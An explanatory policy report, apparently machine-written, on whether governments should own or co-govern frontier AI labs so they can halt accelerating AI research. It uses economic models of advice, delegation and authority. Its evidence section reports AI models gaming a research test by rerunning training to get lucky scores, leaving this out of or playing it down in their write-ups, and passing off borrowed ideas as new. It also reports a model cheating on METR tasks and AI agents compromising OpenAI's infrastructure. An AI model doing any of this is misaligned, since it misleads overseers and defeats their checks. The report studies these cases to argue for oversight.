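# Should governments own or co-govern frontier AI labs so that those who see AI accelerating can also stop it?

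## Who sees AI speeding up and who can stop it

A frontier AI lab is a company or public body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Today's leading labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are in the private sector. Some people who work on AI policy want governments to own such labs outright, run a joint AI programme with them, or take shares in them and seats on their boards. One reason they give is that the labs hold most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development, while governments hold most of the legal power to order a halt.

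They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" more strictly, to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable. The labs are in a long stage between ordinary software tools and Good's explosion, in which people still direct the research and AI does a growing part of it. People disagree about how far through this stage the labs are.

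Acceleration evidence is any evidence that helps settle that disagreement, such as experiment results, internal productivity data, and the scores of models that nobody outside the company has used.

### Why the first signs appear inside companies

A lab usually uses its newest model before anyone else can. This is called internal deployment, and it covers any use of a model within the company, including for research, before or without public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, gave an economic reason to expect more of it. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more to the lab in internal use than on sale, and every gain in research speed helps the leading lab pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues thought that some of the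 most capable systems might never be released.

Company servers therefore hold an unreleased model's scores, the logs of the experiments it ran and the figures for its share of the work, and outsiders learn only what the company decides to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is unusually detailed and gives figures that nobody could have worked out from the products on sale. Until June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

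Independent testers see more than the public does, but on the company's terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement before the model's release. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about it (METR, 2026).

Public benchmarks, the standard tests anyone can use to compare models, are a poor substitute for information from inside the labs. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on that index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to "reasoning" models and put more effort into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Epoch AI also fits a straight line to the period since September 2024, with a rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models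 without reasoning. That looks like a single increase in the rate of progress after a change of method, whereas a feedback loop would keep increasing the rate. But a loop could operate inside the labs for some time before it affected public scores, and Anthropic says that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development.

Outsiders can also test released models on AI research, but the results may understate what the models can do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out a passage in the document accompanying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where the company says it has limited the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models.

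### Evidence that points both ways

Anthropic's essay makes the fullest case that acceleration has already begun. As of May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines rather than their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains.

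Anthropic's experiments are harder to dismiss. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number itself. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which AI agents worked on the open safety problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two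 human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic has not shown that its models can decide what is worth doing. It tested them on 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour, giving Claude the work up to that point and asking for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

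How much this gap matters depends partly on how much AI can speed up a lab's work as a whole. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. A lab where AI does 90% of the work ten times faster would therefore move about 5.3 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the lab would move only ten times faster, because people would still do the remaining 10% at the old pace. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck once Claude wrote most of it. The company argues that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of research, and that models may eventually acquire "research taste" as they have other skills they first failed at. OpenAI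 adds that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

Epoch AI tested an ability that Anthropic's tests leave out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October, examines whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not been trained on the paper describing it. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access, and had to do everything from the first idea to the final analysis.

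GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. The 15% figure is a judgement; a generous marker would have given Sol 35%, but its method slowed training down, and some of its gain came from changes the rules didn't allow. Both models reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. In its private reasoning, Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. Two later models had probably been trained on the paper but still failed to match the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so.

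This is only one test based on one paper, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago. The result is still hard to reconcile with agents beating two researchers by 97% to 23%. The different human baselines probably explain part of the discrepancy, because two people's work over a week is much easier to beat than a method that was good enough to publish and that Epoch AI then chose as a target.

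Other measurements fall in between. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a November pilot, randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the gain from an older model to a newer one, on the kind of task models do best. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own November figures, which are just as uneven. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run its models.

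So a person with full access to a lab would still have to argue about what the evidence means. Access still matters, because the details that changed the verdict in Epoch AI's test were in the transcripts. Anyone who read only the models' own reports would have believed that both had succeeded. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup, so its final score depended heavily on how METR caught and counted the cheating. The tests that labs describe in public can also be small. Prime Intellect points out that OpenAI had reported a test on a single chip for less than a day. Prime Intellect's comparable test, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs by 18 models, with each run on eight high-end chips and some lasting eight days.

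### What "stopping" can mean

If the evidence became alarming, an order to stop could mean halting a release, internal use or a training run, and different people can halt each.

Lab executives can keep a model from the public on their own authority, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and organisations that look after critical software. The cloud providers that rent computers to the labs can also influence a release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* relays reports that Amazon's cloud arm alerted US officials to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, and suggests that such providers may become regulators of a sort. The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The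 government had no settled procedure for doing so, since the executive order of June 2026 asks labs only for voluntary early access to their models. The Cairo Review concludes that nobody has established who has final authority over a release.

None of this affects a feedback loop inside the lab. If the public cannot use a model, the lab can still use it to write code and run experiments, and can run that work on computers that would have served customers.

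Halting internal use means taking the model away from the lab's own researchers. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks a lab that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should do this. Executives could do it at once, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had. A cloud provider could switch off the machines, but unless it knew which jobs the model was running, it would have to shut down much of its customer's business too. It is less clear whether governments could halt internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. That broader meaning might include internal use, but this is only a possible reading of the law, not a power that officials have used.

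Halting a training run prevents the next model from being built. OpenAI did something close to this in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service its training depended on and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7 it put further restrictions on its Astra model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had been taking about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%, so stopping one model barely slowed the lab. Anyone drafting a halt order therefore has to specify what happens to the idle chips.

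Governments have so far sought information about AI training more than they have tried to stop it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters, but it did not give officials the power to halt training. A company's board can in principle order a halt and dismiss executives who refuse, but directors get most of their information from those executives.

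Inside a lab, a handful of people already have both the evidence that AI is speeding up and the authority to act on it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown. Two days earlier, his company had announced strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic says that a single lab could pause tomorrow, but that this would mostly change who is in front. It would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and each could verify that the rest had stopped. Verification would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Such a pact would also need an agreed trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate.

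The proposals for reform differ in whom they would add to that handful of people, and in who could overrule them. In outline:

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who decides on a halt | Who checks the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full government ownership | Officials, and lab staff who now work for the state | The government | Legislature and courts, as far as secrecy allows |
| Joint public-private project | Officials and company staff inside the project | A shared governing body | The partners check each other; the legislature controls the public money |
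| State shares and board seats | State-appointed directors, as far as executives brief them | The company's board, with a state vote or veto | Other shareholders, courts and regulators |
| Private labs under outside oversight | Lab staff, plus regulators and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with near-employee access) | Executives, unless the law lets a regulator order a halt | Regulators, courts, evaluators who may publish, and the press |

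## The argument for joining knowledge and authority

Three of these four arrangements would bring officials inside a lab's own decisions. Spelled out, the reasoning that leads there has six premises:

1. Frontier labs hold most of the acceleration evidence.
2. Labs have reasons to understate it.
3. The state holds most of the legal power to order a halt.
4. Evidence passes from labs to officials slowly, and loses accuracy on the way.
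5. In a fast takeoff, a short period in which AI goes from speeding up research to far outstripping people, that delay costs too much.
6. Only a merger of lab and state removes the gap.

The conclusion is that the state should own frontier labs or hold a binding share in their decisions.

The first four premises are factual: who has the evidence, whether labs slant it, what officials may lawfully stop, and how long news takes to reach them. The fifth, about a fast takeoff, combines a forecast of how quickly research will speed up with a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. The sixth compares institutions, and the conclusion depends on it most, because someone could accept the other five and ask only for better inspectors.

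Labs plainly hold evidence that nobody could recover from their products, but it is much less clear that they understate it. A lab that reports runaway progress risks being halted, and would then lose revenue and perhaps its lead. But the same report attracts investors and recruits, and the most striking published figures so far came from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. OpenAI had a say over what METR published, which gave it an opportunity to slant the evidence but doesn't show that it did so. Much of the state's power depends on laws that legislatures could pass but have not.

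### What a delay costs

Suppose AI has made research ten times faster. The lab takes two months to compile a report on this, officials take two months to check it, and they need two more to decide what to do. In those six months, before anyone stops it, the lab does as much research as it used to do in five years (10 × 6 = 60 months).

These numbers are invented, but in general the progress made during a delay equals the length of the delay multiplied by the speed-up. At the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff estimated for themselves, the same cycle would allow two years of progress at the old pace. If the speed-up rose steadily from tenfold to twentyfold during the cycle, that figure would be seven and a half years. To allow no more than six months of such progress at a tenfold speed-up, officials would have to complete the whole cycle in about 18 days.

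A tenfold speedup is a strong assumption, because Amdahl's law limits the overall gain. The six-month figure is no better supported, since the US government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 without a settled procedure.

Even if both numbers are right, they support speeding up government more than they support a merger. Public ownership might eliminate the two months of reporting, but someone would still have to check whether the speed-up was real, and ministers would still have to decide. If those steps took as long as before, 40 months of progress would happen before ministers decided, instead of 60.

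A standstill rule could save more time by requiring a lab to pause a training run as soon as some measured quantity crossed a threshold. The run would stay paused while officials decided what to do. Many competition laws similarly require companies to wait for clearance before completing a large takeover. The rule's weak point is the measurement, because if the lab takes it, officials again have to rely on the lab's word.

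### A self-interested adviser

Economists have studied that problem since the 1980s under the name of "cheap talk", meaning advice that is free to give and that the listener can't check. They were not writing about AI labs, so wherever this section applies their models to a lab, the application is this report's own illustration.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the sender knows how close the economy is to a recession and the receiver decides how far to cut interest rates. Here the sender is a lab and the receiver is a group of officials. Let *x* be the pace of AI research that would be best for the public given everything the lab knows, on a scale from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (full speed). Before they hear from the lab, officials think every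 value of *x* is equally likely. They want the actual pace to equal *x*, and their loss is the square of the difference between the two. The lab wants a pace of *x* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, or how much faster than *x* it always wants to go.

Officials can't rely on the lab to report *x* exactly. If they believed every report, a lab with a bias of 0.1 that knew *x* to be 0.4 would report 0.5 and get the pace it wanted. Officials would expect this and mark its reports down, the lab would exaggerate more, and exact numbers would become uninformative. Crawford and Sobel showed that the lab can still credibly report a rough range. With *b* = 0.1 there are two ranges, below 0.3 and above it. The lab truthfully reports which one *x* lies in, and officials set the pace at the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A lab that knows *x* is exactly 0.3 would like a pace of 0.4, which is equally far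 from both, so it gains nothing by lying, and a lab with any other *x* does better by telling the truth.

The number of ranges, *N*, is the largest integer for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. It grows as *b*, the gap between the two sides' interests, shrinks. The officials' average loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

Officials could also leave the decision to the lab, which would use everything it knows but always choose *x* + *b*, a constant tilt towards speed. The officials' average loss would then be *b*². Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating beats asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

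Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, compared advice and delegation under the same assumptions as here, and added an option from earlier work by the economist Bengt Holmström. In that option, the principal lets the informed party choose but forbids any choice above 1 − *b*. For a bias of up to one half, this cap reduces the average loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Who sets the pace | Average loss, *b* = 0.1 | Average loss, *b* = 0.3 |
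|---|---|---|
| The lab, freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Officials, on the lab's advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Officials, without asking | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The lab, under a cap | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the smaller bias, officials who rely on the lab's reports lose three times as much as officials who let the lab decide. This gives premise 4 some support, because a fairly small conflict of interest destroys a lot of information. But the remedy in this case would be to leave authority with the lab, which is roughly the current arrangement and the opposite of what advocates of a merger want.

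With the larger bias, *N* falls to 1 and the lab's reports carry no information. Officials do best to ignore them and set the pace at 0.5 every time. This rule is crude, but it works better than letting the lab choose. The two options work equally well at a bias of 1/(2√3), or about 0.29.

Nobody knows what *b* is for a real lab. The model also squares the miss, which treats going too slowly and going too fast as equally bad, but a lab left to itself errs only by going too fast. If going too fast could be catastrophic, delegation looks worse than the table suggests.

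Delegation also loses some of its appeal when officials know less about the lab than the model assumes. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites Ottaviani's earlier finding that advice does better than delegation when the decision-maker is uncertain about the adviser's bias. Officials may well be uncertain about the bias of labs that have reasons both to play acceleration down and to talk it up. The paper also cites Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty, who found that even a small bias doesn't guarantee that delegation is better if the adviser sees only part of what is relevant. Labs do see only part of it, since even their own test results leave room for disagreement.

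The capped lab does best in both columns. With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and affects the lab only when *x* is above 0.8. With a bias of 0.3, the cap is 0.7 and affects the lab only when *x* is above 0.4. To set the cap, officials need to know roughly how biased the lab is, but not the value of *x*. In practice, a cap might be a legal limit on the computing power used in a training run, or on how much computing power a lab may devote to automated research. In *Benefiting from bias*, Ball and Gao found that the best rule still includes a cap on high decisions when the agent has to spend effort to learn anything.

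A cap works only if officials leave the lab alone below it. When a lab with a bias of 0.1 chooses a pace of 0.5, officials can work out that *x* is 0.4 and will be tempted to order 0.4. Once the lab expects such orders, it inflates its choices, which then reveal only a rough range for *x*. An owner can give such an order at any time, so government ownership makes it harder for officials to keep a promise not to intervene below the cap.

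Handing the decision to an outsider makes it easier. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses Crawford and Sobel's model to compare direct talks, a mediator whose recommendation the parties may ignore, and an arbitrator whose decision binds them. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reports from an earlier version of that work that a receiver who can commit to an arbitrator does strictly better than one who uses a mediator. For AI, the arbitrator might be a tribunal that sets the pace under published rules and that ministers cannot overrule.

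### When the choice is stop or go

The comparison changes for a halt because it is a yes-or-no decision. In Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a principal accepts or rejects a project after hearing from an agent who gains something extra if a good project goes ahead.

Suppose the project is a training run that is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The public gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 2 if it is harmful, so officials with no other information would stop it. The lab has run a test, and only it can see the result. It also loses 2 from a harmful run but gains 1 + *b* from a harmless one, so it will recommend going ahead on weaker results than officials would accept if they could see them. With the simplest kind of test in the paper, officials should still follow the recommendation as long as *b* is no more than 3. In that range, taking the lab's advice and leaving the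 decision to the lab have the same outcome. If *b* is greater than 3, officials should ignore the lab and stop the run.

If officials start out optimistic enough to allow the run, they should always listen to the lab. A lab that leans towards going ahead has no motive to raise a false alarm about its own model. (An alarm about a rival's model is another matter.)

Officials who have their own evidence do better when they hear the lab's advice and make the decision themselves than when they delegate it. Garfagnini and colleagues found that keeping the decision also works better for them than a rule requiring both sides to vote yes. An agent who knows that its yes counts only if the principal agrees can safely vote yes on weaker evidence. Company directors on a board where the state's member held a veto would be in a similar position, and might approve runs that they would have questioned if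 the decision had been theirs alone.

Dessein was also sceptical of vetoes and found that keeping one typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Garfagnini and colleagues cite two later results that are more favourable. Marino found that a veto can be worthwhile even when the agent's bias is small, because it deters the agent from proposing some poor projects. Mylovanov found that a veto can work as well as any other arrangement if the principal chooses carefully what happens after it is used. For a training run, the principal would need to decide in advance whether a vetoed run stops for good, shrinks or waits for more tests.

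### Evidence that officials can check

The argument so far has treated the lab's reports as mere talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this tradition from another, which began with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which agents can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Suppose labs can prove how fast their research is going, and officials know that they can. The lab with the mildest results will show them to avoid suspicion. Officials will then suspect that any silent lab has worse results, so the lab with the next mildest results will show them too. This continues until only the lab with the most alarming evidence has any reason to stay quiet, and officials can infer from its silence what it is withholding.

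Unraveling won't be as complete in real labs, because officials may not know which experiments a lab has run, and a lab can avoid running one whose result it would rather not have. But raw logs are much harder to slant than summaries, as Epoch AI found when it compared its models' transcripts with their write-ups. Inspectors who can demand the logs and rerun the tests close some of the gap between what the lab knows and what the state knows, without changing who owns the lab. They also give officials the independent evidence that made them better decision-makers in the stop-or-go model.

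### Owning a lab without understanding it

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows too little will approve whatever the subordinate proposes for fear of picking something worse, which leaves real authority with the subordinate. The paper's examples include company boards that rubber-stamp top executives' proposals.

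This supports the intuition behind a merger, that power is ineffective without knowledge. It also means a government could own a lab without controlling it.

Taking control also has a drawback. In the model, the boss and the subordinate both work to find out which projects are good. The subordinate's work makes a difference only when the boss hasn't independently found out and imposed a different plan, so the subordinate does less of it as the boss investigates more.

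A made-up example shows how this can hurt an owner. Suppose a lab that expects no interference finds a good plan 80% of the time, and its effort, along with that success rate, falls in proportion to the chance *E* that the owner will learn enough to take over. Suppose the lab's favourite plan is worth 90% as much to the owner as the owner's favourite. Ignoring the time and money spent looking, the owner gets on average *E* + 0.72(1 − *E*)² of the best possible result. An owner who never looks gets 0.72. An owner with a 30% chance of learning the facts gets only 0.65, because the lab makes less effort and the owner learns the facts too rarely to make up for it. An owner with a 90% chance gets 0.91.

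The danger is therefore a ministry that knows just enough to interfere. But if the lab's favourite plan is worth only half as much to the owner, the three figures become 0.40, 0.50 and 0.90, and more knowledge always helps. People who think labs and the public want very different things have good reason to worry less about discouraging the labs.

The discouragement also depends on what officials are looking for. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. Hiding a test result is misconduct of this kind. But thinking of an experiment that might reveal a feedback loop takes initiative, and a lab's staff may be slower to suggest such an experiment if they expect an owner to act on the result in a way they would hate.

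For the same reason, a merger could make communication worse. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the boss's withholds information that an independent agent would share, because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule them. When their aims are close, being subordinate can make the agent more open.

In a fast takeoff, an owner would also probably have the least real control over a lab just when a merger seems necessary. Aghion and Tirole found that the more urgent a decision is, the less time the boss spends investigating and the more likely the boss is to rubber-stamp the proposal. A standstill rule helps here too, since it removes the harm from waiting that leads bosses to approve proposals without investigating.

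These arguments don't mean that the state should leave labs alone. In Deimen and Szalay's (2016) model, experts choose what to learn about. Those with the power to decide study only what serves their own interests, while those who must persuade someone else also study what that person cares about. On that reasoning, a lab that has to convince officials before a training run has more reason to look for dangers than a lab that answers to nobody. In Dessein and Holden's (2021) model of hierarchies, people who enjoy power may hold on to decisions that they know too little to make. The problem is worst at the highest level, which is a reason for caution about whoever heads a merged body.

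### When a contract is not enough

The best theoretical support for public ownership comes from Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997). *The Proper Scope of Government* asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. The choice matters only because contracts can't cover every eventuality, and the owner decides whatever they leave open. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny note that a regulation can also be read as an incomplete contract, so their reasoning extends to a private lab under public rules.

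In their model, a manager can work on cutting costs, which harms quality in ways the contract doesn't cover, or on improving quality. A private manager keeps all the savings from cutting costs and bears none of the harm. To be paid for an improvement, that manager has to bargain with the government and gets half its value. A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change. The government could also carry out part of a public manager's ideas through a replacement, which weakens the manager's bargaining position. If a replacement could deliver half of the benefit, the public manager gets only a quarter of the gain, but that gain is calculated after subtracting any harm to quality.

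Private managers therefore cut too many corners, while public managers do too little both to save money and to make improvements. Public ownership is clearly better when the harm from cutting corners nearly cancels the savings, provided that either improvements don't matter much or public staff are about as motivated as private staff to make them.

A frontier lab might cut corners by skipping safety checks to train the next model sooner. The harm from that could far exceed the savings. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny assume in their main analysis that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the savings, so the case for public ownership is stronger here than in that analysis. But improvements matter enormously in AI research, including improvements to safety methods, and this favours private labs.

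Their two military examples differ in the same way. They favour private companies for designing weapons, because innovation is valuable and the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract, but they would keep the armed forces public. If a private company owned a country's nuclear weapons and planned to withhold them in an emergency, or to threaten the country itself, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late, whereas it can dismiss a general on suspicion.

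A frontier lab resembles a weapons designer as long as officials can say in advance what they want from it and test whether they got it. If AI began to improve itself quickly, officials might need to act on a suspicion about something no rule had described, and the lab would then be more like the armed forces.

Hart and colleagues also describe a case that counts against relying on inspectors. In the 1990s the company ESMOR ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. It had won the contract with a low bid, and it hired former warehouse guards. It told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials who worked on the premises, and it encouraged the service to reassign an official who had complained. In June 1995 the detainees rioted, and the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Having officials in the building had not been enough,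 but the immigration service had also failed to use powers it already had under the contract, and changing the owner doesn't fix that.

### Why "only a merger" does not follow

If labs favour speed and officials can't check what they say, these models support the premise that evidence becomes less accurate as it passes from labs to the state. They also support the broader idea that a right to stop a lab is of little use to officials who don't know what the lab is doing. The models can't show whether labs favour speed or how fast a takeoff would be.

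The word "only" is harder to defend. Caps, inspectors with access to raw logs, and standstill rules each address part of the gap while the lab stays private. A merger moves the gap inside the government, because ministers who buy a lab still don't know what its scientists know. The scientists become public employees, but they may want their project to succeed as much as they did before, and they will still decide what to tell the people above them.

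Even the need to act on suspicion doesn't settle whether governments should own the labs. Hart and colleagues remark that the right to use a facility for the time being may be what counts, rather than title to it. A legislature could give officials a standing right to stop a training run without proving a breach, and leave everything else about the lab in private hands. This right would be open to abuse and would need a limit on how long a stop could last, but it would transfer much less to the government than taking over the whole company.

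The best remaining argument for a merger is that it would change what people in the lab want. A public manager who keeps little of the gain from cutting corners has less reason to cut them. Aghion and Tirole treat the match between a boss's aims and a subordinate's as given, but they note that a boss might improve it through recruitment, training and career design, all of which a public owner could use.

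In Crawford and Sobel's model, that would mean a smaller bias, *b*. A private lab with a bias of 0.3 leaves the public with a loss of 0.054 under a cap. A public owner who relied on its scientists' advice would do better only if ownership brought their bias below about 0.18. If the owner also kept a cap, any reduction in bias would help. Both comparisons assume that the owner wants what the public wants, and a government in a hurry to have the technology would bring a bias of its own.

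## The case for full government ownership

If the state owned a frontier lab, an official who wanted to stop a training run could order public employees to stop it. The argument for government ownership as a way to stop AI depends on that advantage, but few of the people who call for nationalization (the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, with or without the owners' consent) start from it. Some want to keep AI away from foreign spies, some want the public to share the profits, and others distrust the people who run the companies. Their plans differ because their aims do, and some would create an owner with little interest in stopping a training run.

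### Different reasons for public ownership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known security case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of AGI project (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). He expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in a year or less, and thought no start-up could handle the result. He also thought that the labs could not keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that decisions about a technology with so much military value needed a proper chain of command.

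Aschenbrenner's proposal is partly an argument for joining knowledge with authority, since he wanted whoever made decisions during an intelligence explosion to answer to the president. But its main purpose was to stay ahead of China. A secure lead would also leave some time to work on safety. He didn't insist on public ownership, and imagined something closer to defence contracting, with labs and cloud companies in a joint venture led by the state.

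Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, asked in a 2023 Politico essay (reposted by Portside as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*) whether company bosses or the elected government should hold "AI's nuclear codes". He proposed a federal "Humane AI Commission", run by AI experts, that would take over the most advanced models and leave the rest of the industry private. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow and would hurt small companies.

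Jennings didn't expect ownership to make AI easier to understand. He once had full access to the code, data and patents of a face-recognition system called NeuralEye, but never found out how it had spotted a resemblance between a colleague and the colleague's son. He also opposed a pause, because he thought China would gain most from it. His commission could stop a lab, but by his own reasoning it would rarely want to.

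His proposal drew loosely on the US Atomic Energy Commission, according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*. Congress created the commission in 1946 to take charge of nuclear technology, but ended its monopoly in 1954 with a law that let private companies commercialize the technology under federal oversight. The National Interest (2025) credits that law for the American nuclear industry's later success. The commission then both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. An AI commission that owned the frontier labs and also decided when they had to stop would have the same conflict of interest.

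Others doubt that the comparison with nuclear technology is very useful. OODA Loop, a technology news site, argues that federal ownership with private operators would repeat mistakes that stifled innovation. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, writes that the analogy breaks down quickly, though he thinks some institutions that grew out of the wartime bomb programme could help with AI.

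Security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders want public ownership for almost the opposite reason to Aschenbrenner's. Their August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, starts from the possibility that the companies will fail. Models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give similar ones away. If investors give up on the two labs, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and separate their research from their computing. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices.

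They want the public to have open models that carry no advertising and are trained only on properly licensed data. They call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful", so their case does not rely on evidence that AI is accelerating. Their agency could still slow AI down, because it would decide how much computing to use for training by weighing the costs and benefits to the public. Its open models would also conflict with Aschenbrenner's project, which had to keep its models secret.

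The journalist Spencer Ackerman comes closest to the argument about evidence in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), where he points out that most people have "no visibility into the labs". An Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while many outsiders suspect that such forecasts are meant to excite investors. Ackerman says the public can't tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He also objects to a bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, regulators would block a model under the bill only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

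Ackerman's complaint, however, is about what the public can see, and a state-owned lab might publish less than a private one. Ownership would give officials the evidence, but this would help his readers only if those officials were more open or more trustworthy than the executives they replaced.

Economic arguments for government ownership do not depend on whether AI is accelerating. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes the jobs that AI may destroy and the damage that a collapse in AI investment could do to the world economy. European governments set a precedent after the Second World War, when they took over critical infrastructure because so much depended on it (Euronews, 2026). But wanting a share of AI's profits is a reason to keep the lab running at full speed, because a treasury that relied on the income would lose money from a halt, just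 as shareholders do now.

### Nationalization in draft bills

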